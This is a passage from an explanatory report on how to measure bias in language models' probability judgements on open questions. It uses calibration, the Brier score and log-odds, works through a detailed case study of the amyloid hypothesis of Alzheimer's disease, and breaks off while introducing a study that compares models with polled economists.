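# Measuring bias in language models' judgements on open scientific and practical questions

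## What counts as bias when a question is still open?

Language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Researchers ask them which of two hypotheses is more likely to be right, or which experiment to run next, and doctors and patients ask them whether a treatment works. Many of these questions are open, meaning that the evidence available at a given date does not settle the answer.

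Bias here means error that goes in the same direction over many answers. It is fairly easy to find on a settled question, because someone can check the answers against a key. When a question is still open there is no key, and a model may lean towards the majority view in a field, the hypothesis with the most papers behind it, or a number that happened to be in the prompt, while any single answer still looks reasonable. Showing bias therefore requires some other standard. Most of the tools come from the theory of forecasting, much of which meteorologists developed for a similar problem, where nobody knows today whether it will rain tomorrow but some forecasters are plainly better than others.

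### How a model could pick up a field's preferences

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With text, the usual exercise is to predict the next word. The result is a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having learned the distribution of language in its training text.

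That distribution records how people write. If nine in ten sentences about a disease name the same cause, a model that predicts well will complete such a sentence with that cause about nine times in ten. The frequency is only as good a guide to the truth as the writing is, and scientific writing is repetitive. Dozens of reviews and introductions can describe the same trial without adding any evidence.

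Post-training then reshapes the base model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), researchers in 2025 traced part of the sameness of post-trained models' prose to raters' shared preference for familiar text, which they called typicality bias. That finding concerns writing in general. On science questions, a rater who remembers the textbook view may likewise mark down a minority hypothesis as a mistake, but this is a conjecture.

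The other common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives a reward only when a checker confirms the answer, as it can in mathematics and programming. Open questions have no checker, so training scientific judgement this way requires a substitute for the truth. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations. From 2.1 million papers they built 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, and trained models to judge which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised one mid-sized model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. They then used the trained judge to reward a second model for proposing research ideas that beat rival ideas. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) did something similar with more than 100,000 computer science papers in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*.

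Training a model on citations deliberately teaches it the field's preferences. Tong and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that citations add up to a community's long-run verdict. That is partly fair, but a citation shows only that other researchers took up a paper, and they may take up a hypothesis that is fruitful and fashionable but false.

A model's answers can also shift after training, because many systems run a search and paste the results into the prompt. The answer then moves towards whatever the retrieved pages support. In *Consensus machines* (The Climate Brink, November 2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather argues that pre-training, post-training and retrieval all push answers towards the mainstream, and that this is mostly good on climate change or vaccines. Whether it is also good on open questions depends on how much the mainstream view deserves to be believed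 there, and quantifying that has to start with the model's own degree of belief.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model can express its degree of belief in a claim as a probability. A probability of 70% means the model rates the claim more likely true than false, but with a substantial chance that it is false. A single outcome can't show that the 70% was wrong, but comparing many such probabilities with outcomes can show that they are wrong as a group, which can happen in two separate ways.

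Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. For example, about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability should be true. Discrimination is how well the model gives true claims higher probabilities than false ones, whatever the exact numbers. The table shows the probabilities that three imaginary models gave to ten invented claims before anyone knew the outcomes. Five of the claims turned out to be true.

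| Claim | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 2 | true | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | true | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 4 | true | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 5 | true | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | false | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| 7 | false | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 8 | false | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 9 | false | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | false | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

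Model A is perfectly calibrated, since half of the claims it put at 50% are true, but its estimates don't help a reader choose between those claims. Model B discriminates perfectly, because it ranks every true claim above every false one, but it is badly calibrated, since all the claims it put at 30% are true. Model C ranks claims 5 and 6 in the wrong order, but four of its five 80% claims and one of its five 20% claims are true, so it is calibrated and discriminates fairly well.

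The same split turns up in real models. Khaitan and Ortega (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least an even chance of settling, and then attempt 87 of them. Its probabilities were off as numbers but pointed in the right direction, which puts it nearer to Model B than to Model A. (The attempts had no fixed budget, so the success rate is a rough yardstick.)

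### The Brier score, and why honesty pays under it

The last row of the table combines both qualities in one number. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. For Model C, eight claims have a gap of 0.2 between pᵢ and oᵢ and add 0.04 each, while claims 5 and 6 have a gap of 0.8 and add 0.64 each. The total is 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.16. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25 whatever the outcomes, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

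Models A and B tie at that mark for opposite reasons, and a decomposition reviewed by Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, separates them. The expected score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall share of true claims. For Model A that is 0 − 0 + 0.25, and for Model B it is 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25. Model B's trouble is curable: read its 30% as 100% and its 10% as 0%, and the score drops to zero. Relabelling does nothing for Model A. (Model C comes to 0 − 0.09 + 0.25.)

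Optimizing for calibration alone is risky. Resin re-examined a method for correcting the probabilities of image classifiers. On images from a hundred categories, the method cut miscalibration by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A language model could similarly score well on calibration by giving uninformative probabilities on open questions.

The Brier score has another property that matters here. Suppose a forecaster really believes a claim has probability p but announces q. With probability p the claim is true and the penalty is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The expected penalty, which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) uses in its proof, is

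L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster announces, and the other is smallest, at zero, when q = p. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if the honest probability always does at least as well on average as any other, and strictly proper if it always does better. Glenn Brier, who proposed the score in 1950, remarked then that forecasters could not game it, according to *Classifier Calibration* (2021).

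Plausible alternatives fail this test. If the penalty is the plain gap instead of the squared gap, the person who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating gives a better expected score. Grading answers only as right or wrong has a related fault. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" then earns nothing while a guess might earn a point, so guessing is always the better policy. Most of the popular tests they examined grade this way.

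Training on such grades affects how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained one model on correctness alone and another with a Brier penalty added to the reward. On questions of the kind used in training, the two were almost equally accurate (63.0% and 62.1%), but the average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone and 0.03 for the other. On six other sets of questions, training on correctness alone widened the gap from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46. All these questions had known answers, but nobody can compute the Brier penalty for an open question until the outcome is known.

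### Log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of how far something moves a belief. Going from 50% to 51% takes very little evidence, while going from 98% to 99% takes enough to roughly double the odds. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, correct for this. A belief of 80% has odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. A belief of 50% has log-odds of zero, and one of 20% has log-odds of −1.39.

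On this scale, the strengths of independent pieces of evidence can be added. A result that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false adds 1.39, which raises a belief of 50% to 80%. A second, independent result of the same strength adds another 1.39 and raises the belief to about 94%. The two results are equally strong, even though the first raises the belief by 30 percentage points and the second by about 14. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) use the scale in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* to measure how models update their beliefs on biological data.

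### Three biases and what would reveal them

Consensus overweighting means giving a claim more probability because experts accept it than the record of similarly accepted claims warrants. To detect it, one collects claims that experts accepted to a similar degree at some date, then compares the share that survived with the average probability the model gave them. If 80% survived and the model gave them 95% on average, the model's log-odds were about 2.9, while the record supports about 1.4. The result depends on which claims are counted as similar. A record drawn from clinical guidelines will differ from one drawn from physics textbooks, and a critic can always object to the selection. One must also show that the experts' acceptance caused the excess, for instance by asking the model about the same evidence with and without a statement of what experts think.

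Popularity bias means favouring a hypothesis because it is often written about, beyond what its evidence supports. A model shows this bias if, given pairs of hypotheses with equally good evidence but very different numbers of papers, it reliably prefers the one with more. Good pairs are hard to find because researchers write more about hypotheses with strong evidence. Widely accepted hypotheses also tend to be written about often, as happened with the amyloid hypothesis, long the leading account of what causes Alzheimer's disease. But researchers may write constantly about an idea that most of them doubt, and an idea that everybody takes for granted may hardly appear in papers at all.

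Anchoring is a shift in judgement towards an uninformative number or earlier answer. To test for it, researchers can ask a model to estimate a drug's success rate many times, mentioning a randomly drawn 10 in some prompts and a randomly drawn 90 in others. If the estimates differ consistently between the two, the model is anchoring. The number has to be uninformative, because a model that moves towards a competent colleague's estimate may be responding correctly to evidence.

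### When agreeing with experts is correct

The same caution applies to consensus. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that when most experts accept a theory, people who cannot assess it directly have evidence that it is true, unless they have some special reason to distrust those experts. Jury theorems, which Dietrich and Spiekermann survey in *Jury Theorems* (2021), make this reasoning exact. If each judge is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority verdict is right about 65% of the time with three judges, about 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. A model that ignored such a majority would be discarding information.

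The strength of expert agreement as evidence depends on how independently the experts reached their views. Experts read the same papers, train in the same laboratories and feel pressure to conform. Dellsén's example is N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that René Blondlot announced in the early twentieth century and that several other French physicists then reported seeing. Suppose experts come to agree on a hypothesis 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Their agreement is then four times as likely if the hypothesis is true, so it adds 1.39 to the log-odds, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 80%. If social pressure raises those figures to 90% and 60%, agreement becomes more common but adds only 0.41, which raises 50% to 60%.

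Dellsén concludes from this that a little dissent can make the remaining agreement stronger evidence, because complete unanimity is what we would expect if everyone had simply followed the majority. He restricts the argument to theories that experts might plausibly be wrong about, which covers most open questions but not, for example, the shape of the Earth.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller asks when shared knowledge is the best explanation of an agreement. His conditions are that the experts apply the same standards of evidence, that several different lines of evidence seem to point the same way, and that the group is socially diverse. As an example of a worse kind of agreement, he describes a 1956 joint report on atomic radiation in which leading American geneticists hid large disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take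 over the subject. A model that learned from the published report would pick up the apparent agreement without the disagreements behind it.

Dellsén's layperson has little to go on except the experts' verdict, but a language model may also have the trial results, either in its training text or in the prompt. Because the experts based their verdict on those same trials, a model that gives the verdict full weight on top of the results counts part of the evidence twice.

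### Three standards for showing a bias

Later outcomes are the most direct standard. Researchers record a model's probabilities, wait until the questions resolve, and compute calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. They need many questions. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% to each of twenty independent claims, chance alone will typically move the share that comes true by about 7 percentage points either way. With a hundred claims, the typical variation is still about 3 points. Waiting is slow, and although using old controversies saves time, the model's training text may already include how they were resolved. In many fields, the "outcome" is itself a later expert consensus, which may also be wrong.

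Researchers can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other even when nobody knows the right answer. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%, and the probability that two claims are both true cannot be higher than the probability of either one. Suppose a model gives 70% to "this drug slows the disease" and, when asked separately, 45% to "this drug does not slow the disease". These add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which. Passing this test proves little, because Model A in the table also passes by giving 50% to every claim.

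The remaining standard is that irrelevant changes to a question should not affect the answer. Reordering the answer options, rewording the question without altering its meaning or inserting a random number should not change the model's probability. Because the researcher can assign these changes at random, such a test shows cause and effect, which outcomes alone rarely do. Models often give different answers to an identical prompt, so researchers have to compare averages over repeated runs. Disagreements tend to be about which changes are irrelevant. The order of options in a multiple-choice question clearly is, but the sentence "most specialists accept this" is relevant information, so a model that changes its probability after reading it has not yet shown bias.

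Anchoring is therefore the easiest of the three biases to establish, because a random number is irrelevant by construction and nobody has to know the true answer. Establishing popularity bias requires either an argument that the evidence on both sides is equal or outcomes to compare. Consensus overweighting is the hardest to establish. A model could give 99% to every claim that experts accept and 1% to every denial, give the same answers when the questions are reworded, and satisfy both coherence and indifference. Only a record of how often experts turned out to be right could show that 99% was too high.

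## What does the amyloid hypothesis show about the problem?

For about thirty years, most research into the cause of Alzheimer's disease has started from the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that a protein fragment called amyloid-β builds up in the brain and sets off the damage that causes dementia. Critics blame this commitment for decades of failed drugs, and a language model trained on the field's papers may well favour the hypothesis as a result. But nobody has refuted the hypothesis, and recent drug trials support part of it, so a model whose judgements go against it is not automatically less biased than one whose judgements agree with it.

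### The hypothesis and the genetic evidence

Brain cells make amyloid-β by cutting up a larger protein, amyloid precursor protein (APP). In Alzheimer's disease, the fragments clump into plaques, and another protein, tau, misfolds and forms tangles inside neurons. In 1992, Hardy and Higgins proposed that amyloid comes first and leads to the tangles, neuron death and finally dementia. *Your Review* (2025), a critical essay by an anonymous molecular neuroscientist, recounts how quickly the field and the drug companies accepted this "amyloid cascade".

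Schneider-Joseph, an engineer who spent six months reading the literature, defends a newer version of the hypothesis in which amyloid does most of its harm through tau (*In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*). On this account, plaques start to form at least 15 years before doctors can detect symptoms. Once there is enough amyloid, tau damage spreads from the memory regions through the rest of the brain. This would explain why patients' impairment matches the amount of tau damage well but the amount of plaque poorly. The account also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can say that any healthy person with plaques is at an early stage.

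The best evidence that amyloid is a cause comes from rare families in which Alzheimer's begins unusually early. The New York Review of Books recounts that biochemists had found pieces of APP in the plaques, and that geneticists studying these families found just three disease genes, all connected with APP. One is the gene for APP, and the other two affect the enzyme that cuts amyloid-β out of it. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the chromosome that carries the APP gene, and two-thirds of them have Alzheimer's by age sixty.

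Inherited cases make up only about 1% of Alzheimer's cases. Schneider-Joseph argues that the common form must have the same cause because it follows the same course. In both forms, plaques first appear in the same brain networks, and tau misfolds into the same shape, although it can take at least seven other shapes in other diseases. This is a good argument, but different triggers could still lead to the same later stages. The genetic evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that excess amyloid can cause Alzheimer's than for the claim that it causes most cases.

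### The complaint about rival hypotheses

In 1995 Athena Neurosciences announced a mouse engineered to reproduce Alzheimer's disease, and a commentary in *Nature* suggested that the argument over amyloid was settled, "perhaps for good". *Your Review* points out that the mouse made at least ten times as much APP as the human patient it was compared with. Schneider-Joseph agrees that the early mice were poor models, since mice don't naturally develop the tau damage.

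According to *Your Review*, premature confidence of this kind sent billions of dollars towards a narrow set of drugs and left other explanations short of money and attention. One is that infections, such as herpesvirus infections, cause Alzheimer's. Schneider-Joseph accepts that infections may start some cases, but thinks they do so by making the brain deposit amyloid, which probably helps to fight microbes.

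How a field spent its money affects how strongly a lack of evidence counts against the rivals of its favoured hypothesis, though it doesn't show whether that hypothesis is true. Suppose a rival starts at 20%. If it had been well funded, it might have had an 80% chance of producing convincing evidence by now if true, and a 10% chance if false. Finding no such evidence would then cut its probability to about 5%. With little funding, those chances might be only 20% and 5%, and finding no convincing evidence would leave its probability at about 17%. A model that treats a little-studied hypothesis as if it had been thoroughly tested without success will therefore be too confident in the well-studied one.

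The same complaint often includes the scandal over a 2006 paper in *Nature*, which reported that a soluble cluster of amyloid-β called Aβ*56 impaired memory in rats. *Science* published evidence in 2022 that someone had manipulated images in the paper, and *Nature* retracted it in 2024. The claim about Aβ*56 depended on that paper, and so did some of the wider interest in soluble clusters as the toxic form of amyloid. The 1992 hypothesis and the discovery of the family mutations came earlier and did not depend on it. The results of the later drug trials don't depend on it either, because those trials compared patients on a drug with patients on placebo.

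*Your Review* takes the apparent fabrication to suggest that targeting plaques may have been a dead end from the start. That doesn't follow, because the 2006 paper was about Aβ*56, which is not a plaque. A retraction should remove only the support that the retracted paper had added. If the 2006 paper had raised a model's log-odds for the amyloid hypothesis by 0.2, the retraction should lower them by 0.2.

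### What the drug trials found

Drug companies have tested the hypothesis mainly with antibodies, proteins that attach to amyloid and help the body remove it. The table gives plaque measurements for seven of these antibodies, collected by Santos and da Silva (2026) in *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease*. Researchers use brain scans to measure plaque in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of a healthy young brain and 100 of a patient with Alzheimer's. The cutoffs for "low amyloid" differ slightly between trials.

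| Antibody | Change in plaque | Patients reaching low amyloid | Effect on decline in large trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bapineuzumab | no reduction | – | none shown |
| Solanezumab | no reduction | – | none shown |
| Crenezumab | no significant change | – | none shown |
| Gantenerumab | −66 and −56 centiloids in two trials | 28% and 27% | none shown |
| Aducanumab | −64 and −54 centiloids in two trials | 48% and 31% | slower decline in the first trial only |
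| Lecanemab | −59 centiloids | 67% | slower decline |
| Donanemab | −88 centiloids | 80% | slower decline |

Schneider-Joseph argues that the failures are consistent with the hypothesis because the failed antibodies were bad at clearing plaque. That is plainly right for the first three. Gantenerumab is a harder case, since it lowered plaque by about as much as lecanemab did. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that few of its patients reached low plaque levels. The table fits that reply, but seven drugs are too few to show that reaching a low level is what matters.

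Lecanemab and donanemab are the two anti-amyloid antibodies with full regulatory approval. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* (Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz, 2026) reviews their trials, which measured decline on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). Clinicians use this 18-point scale to rate memory and daily functioning, and higher scores are worse. In the lecanemab trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Scores worsened by 1.21 points on the drug and 1.66 on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. In the donanemab trial of 1,736 people, the drug reduced decline by 0.67 points (about 36%) among those with less tau damage and by 0.70 points (about 29%) among all participants.

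The difference in points was almost the same among patients with less tau damage as in the full group. The percentage was larger among patients with less tau damage mainly because they declined more slowly on placebo. Defenders like to cite that larger percentage because their account predicts that earlier treatment works better.

Both drugs can cause brain swelling. Scans showed it in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 24.0% on donanemab, against about 2% on placebo. Most cases had no symptoms, but side effects can reveal who is getting the drug, which may influence a clinician's ratings.

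There is a bitter dispute over whether half a point is worth having. In April 2026 a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, pooled 17 trials covering all seven antibodies and 20,342 participants. The pooled difference was roughly 0.29 points on the CDR-SB. The review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, called the effect on thinking and dementia severity "trivial" and advised researchers to work on other mechanisms.

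*Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease* (Tijms, van Harten and colleagues, 2026) objects that averaging such different drugs hides what the better ones do. Santos and da Silva agree that an average can't test whether clearing plaque helps if it includes drugs that never cleared it. They also report a finding less favourable to the review's critics, that a meta-analysis of lecanemab and aducanumab alone found an effect on the CDR-SB only about one-sixth larger than the pooled one. In October, *Competing values, conflicting views* (Lasserson and Sarkar, 2026) described the Cochrane reviewers' reply that the benefit falls below the threshold for clinical importance whether one looks at the whole class or at a single drug.

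Schneider-Joseph argues that the 18-point scale makes the effect look smaller than it is. Patients on placebo worsened by only about 1.7 points in the lecanemab trial, so a drug that stopped all decline could not have gained more than that. This is correct, and it means that some thresholds are unreachable in 18 months, but it doesn't show that patients notice the 0.45 points they do gain. The benefit might grow over the years, but the evidence for that is weaker. Pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports that patients who stayed on lecanemab for five years had a 36% lower risk of moving to the next stage of the disease than untreated patients from other studies, who may have differed in other ways.

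Santos and da Silva also cite an analysis that used differences in plaque removal between trials to estimate the benefit of removal at about 0.06 CDR-SB points for every 10 centiloids. That implies about 0.35 points for lecanemab and 0.53 for donanemab, a little less than their trials found. Even removing 100 centiloids would reduce decline by only 0.6 points over the length of a trial. The estimate assumes that the drugs affect thinking only through amyloid, but it is hard to reconcile with either the view that clearing plaque does nothing or the hope that clearing more of it in patients who already have symptoms will stop the disease.

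### Four claims under one name

People who argue about "the amyloid hypothesis" are often arguing about different claims. At least four go by that name.

| Claim | Main evidence for it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid builds up early, years before symptoms | brain scans; inherited cases | little |
| Removing amyloid slows decline | lecanemab and donanemab trials | small effect; side effects may have revealed who got the drug |
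| Amyloid is the main cause of most cases | genetics; similar course of inherited and common forms | inherited cases are rare; removing plaque leaves most of the decline |
| Amyloid is the best target for the next research dollar | working drugs exist, and earlier treatment may do better | other targets may now offer more for the money |

A model could be right to give the early build-up claim 98% and still be overconfident in giving the main-cause claim 95%. The lecanemab result shows why. Suppose a trial would find a result like this 80% of the time if removing amyloid slows decline and 5% of the time if it does not, where the 5% allows for clinicians guessing who was on the drug. The result is then 16 times as likely if removing amyloid slows decline, so it adds 2.77 to the log-odds of that claim and raises a belief of 50% to 94%.

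The same result is much weaker evidence that amyloid is the main cause. A slowing of about 30% is unsurprising if amyloid causes most cases but doctors treat it too late, and also if amyloid is one of several causes. Suppose the chance of such a result is 50% under the first explanation and 40% under the second. The result then adds only 0.22 to the log-odds that amyloid is the main cause, which raises a belief of 60% to 65%. A model that goes to 95% has treated good evidence for one claim as equally good evidence for another.

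The mistake has a cost under the Brier score. If 65% is the right probability for the main-cause claim, a model that answers 95% can expect a penalty of 0.32, against 0.23 for the honest answer. It would do better to say 50% and take 0.25. (These inputs are invented, and a specialist could reasonably start from a higher figure because of the genetics.)

The claim about the next research dollar is different again, because it compares investments. Amyloid could be the main cause and still be a poor investment if drug companies have already paid for the obvious trials, or if most patients seek treatment after tau has replaced amyloid as the main driver of the disease. It could also be a good investment without being the main cause, because the tools are ready.

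New results can change this claim without affecting the others much. In November 2026 researchers presented two-year results for diranersen, a drug that targets tau. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports 38% less decline on the CDR-SB at one dose, a difference of 1.09 points. That is more than either antibody achieved, but the trial was smaller and at an earlier stage. Pharmaphorum also notes that higher doses had worked less well in the trial's earlier results. If the benefit holds up in the larger trial planned for 2027, the case for spending the next dollar on tau will be stronger. That would still fit Schneider-Joseph's account, in which amyloid starts the process and tau does the damage.

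### Asking the same claims at three dates

Splitting the hypothesis into separate claims also lets a researcher test a model on it. The researcher could ask the model for the probability of each claim as of the end of 2005, the end of 2015, and today. Each question would come in two versions, one with only the date and the claim, and one that adds a neutral summary of the trials that had reported by that date. The researcher would average many answers for each combination of date and version.

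The claim put to a model has to be worded exactly. "Removing amyloid slows decline" could become "an antibody that clears most plaque will slow worsening on the CDR-SB, compared with placebo, over 18 months". Without the comparison and the scale, a model's "no" might only reflect the view, which Cochrane holds, that the benefit is too small to matter.

The summaries would differ a great deal. In 2005 the main trial evidence came from a study of an amyloid vaccine, which had stopped early because about 6% of patients developed brain inflammation. By 2015 bapineuzumab and solanezumab had failed in large trials. Today's summary would include lecanemab, donanemab, the Cochrane review and its critics, and diranersen.

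Adding the 2015 summary should somewhat lower the probability a model gives the slowing claim, but not to near zero, because neither failed antibody removed plaque. The probability it gives the early build-up claim should hardly change. A model that lowers all four probabilities together is treating the hypothesis as a single claim, and one that raises them all together after reading about lecanemab is making the same mistake.

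If a model gives the slowing claim a probability of 95% as of 2015, before the successful trials, it is probably using later results, a problem known as hindsight leakage. If it gives the same answer with and without the summary, that may be harmless, because it may already know the trials from its training text. The researcher can check by substituting an invented trial with the opposite result, clearly labelled as hypothetical. If the answer still doesn't change, the model isn't basing it on the trial evidence.

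If a model gives the main-cause claim a 95% probability at every date, whatever the summary contains, it may be overweighting consensus, or it may be putting great weight on the genetics, most of which was known by 2005. The researcher can separate the two by showing the genetic evidence with and without a sentence about what most specialists believe, and looking for the double counting described earlier.

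A low probability needs the same scrutiny as a high one. Schneider-Joseph observes that the hypothesis remains popular among Alzheimer's researchers while most press coverage of it is negative, so a model could lean either way depending on which it draws on more. A simple check is to tell the model that the 2006 paper was retracted. If its probability that amyloid is the main cause of Alzheimer's falls from 70% to 30%, it has reacted to the scandal far more than the paper's weight as evidence justifies.

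Four related claims from one controversy are too few to show that a model is biased in general. The main-cause claim also has no outcome to score against, though that may change. Schneider-Joseph has offered a bet that within 12 years a treatment aimed only at amyloid will slow decline by at least 75%. He says he would count the prediction as refuted early if a trial cleared amyloid thoroughly and safely before symptoms began and still made no substantial progress towards that figure.

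An earlier trial in people without symptoms could not settle this because it used solanezumab, which can't remove existing plaques. BioSpace's *Lilly’s Alzheimer’s Struggles Continue as Preclinical Disease Asset Fails Phase III* reports that amyloid kept accumulating in both groups and that the drug brought no significant benefit. Better tests are under way. Slides from ASPE (2026), the US health department's planning office, listed a donanemab trial in people without symptoms as due within about a year and a lecanemab trial as due in 2028. If a model gives its probabilities for those results now, the results can't have been in its training data.

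## Do models give expert consensus too much weight?

Testing whether a model generally gives expert consensus too much weight requires many more claims than the four about amyloid. For each claim, a researcher needs to know how strongly experts support it, what probability the model gives it, and whether it held up later. The studies in this section compare models with experts in detail but lack the later outcomes, so they show a good deal of agreement but not whether it is excessive.

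### Measuring the consensus

Polling experts is the most direct way to learn what they think. Since 2011, the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets has polled panels of leading academic economists on statements about trade, taxes, banking and similar topics. Each economist chooses one of five answers from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", or abstains, and rates their confidence from 1 to 10. The results depend on who is on the panel, and most fields have no such panel.

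Where nobody has run a survey, researchers can try to extract the consensus from papers. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026), Cheng, He and colleagues tried this for high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at temperatures too high for the standard theory to explain. They started with 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited 10% from each year. A language model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on its support for each of nine rival mechanisms. It found some support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers.

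Early papers mostly explained superconductivity by vibrations of the crystal lattice. After the discovery of copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s, many papers favoured magnetic fluctuations or strong interactions between electrons. The discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride in the early 2000s then strengthened the case for vibrations again. In some of these cases, physicists were explaining different materials rather than changing their minds. A statement of the consensus therefore needs to specify the material and the date. In medicine, for example, leaving out the date could cause a model that repeats an outdated conclusion to be counted as agreeing with experts.

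The answer also depends on how one counts support. Cheng and colleagues recalculated it by multiplying each paper's score by its citations and by a factor that favours newer techniques, so a technique introduced in 1986 counts about 14% as much as one introduced in 2026. With these weights, support in the copper-based materials moved towards charge density waves, in which electrons bunch together in a regular pattern. The citation data don't show whether a citing paper agrees or objects, and Cheng and colleagues warn that citations need not reflect the truth. They couldn't test how well citations reflect it here because nobody yet knows the right mechanism.

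In a rescored sample of 50 papers, rewording the prompts made little difference, while switching to another model made the most, even though all the models came from OpenAI. Measuring the consensus with one language model and then testing another against it is risky, because an error that both make will look like agreement with experts. The same risk applies to the system in *Quantifying Scientific Consensus in Biomedical Hypotheses via LLM-Assisted Literature Screening*, in which a model reads papers one at a time and judges whether each supports or contradicts a biomedical hypothesis.

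Reading too few papers causes a different error. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, took claims from databases maintained by specialist curators and used the curators' records to label each claim supported or refuted. On 406 claims from molecular biology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the label 60.3% of the time after reading one abstract chosen by experts, but only 52.2% after reading five abstracts from a search. It often called a claim refuted when the abstracts only failed to support it. A system that kept searching and recorded the relevant facts from each paper matched the label nearly 80% of the time. A consensus measured from a few abstracts may therefore seem weaker than it is, and a model that agrees with the real consensus will then appear to give experts too much weight.

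### A test for overweighting

Given a measure of expert support, a pair of regressions could detect overweighting. (This test is an illustration, not an established method.) For each claim, let c be the share of experts who support it, m the model's probability, and e a measure of the evidence, such as the log-odds that the trial results alone would justify. The researcher fits

log-odds of m = a + b × (log-odds of c) + g × e

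and then fits the same equation to what happened:

log-odds that the claim holds up = α + β × (log-odds of c) + γ × e

The coefficient b measures how much the model's probability rises with expert support when the evidence e stays the same, and β measures how much it should rise. If b is larger than β, the model gives consensus too much weight. A large b alone doesn't show this, because experts often know things that e leaves out, which makes β large too.

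In the earlier example, 80% of the claims that experts accept survive. Suppose those claims have 95% expert support, half of the claims with 50% support survive, and the evidence as measured by e is equally good for all of them. Then β is the log-odds of 80% divided by the log-odds of 95%, or 1.39/2.94 = 0.47. A model that answers 95% for the widely supported claims and 50% for the others has a b of 1, about twice what the record warrants.

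A model that gives expert consensus too much weight treats the share of experts who support a claim as the probability that it is true. If every expert thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, all of them may say they support it, even though each gives it a 20% chance of being false.

A model that is overconfident about everything would also have too large a b, but its evidence coefficient, g, would be too large by a similar factor. If both are about twice what they should be, for example, moderating all the model's answers would fix the problem. If b is twice β while g equals γ, the model gives too much weight to consensus in particular.

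The test can also wrongly suggest that a well-informed model gives consensus too much weight. Suppose that half of the claims with 95% support should get a probability of 95% and the other half 65%, and that the model assigns each claim the right probability. Its average probability is 80%, as it should be, but its average log-odds are 1.78 instead of 1.39, which raises b to 0.61. The researcher can avoid this by fitting a logistic curve directly to the model's probabilities, as one would to the outcomes, instead of fitting a straight line to their log-odds.

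### Models and economists

The study closest to this test uses the Clark Center's polls. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026), from Boğaziçi University, compared 15 models from five companies with 179 economists, who had given 45,983 responses to 885 statements. The prompt told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose one of the five answers, justify it in a sentence or two and rate its confidence. An answer counted as correct if it matched the economists' most common answer.

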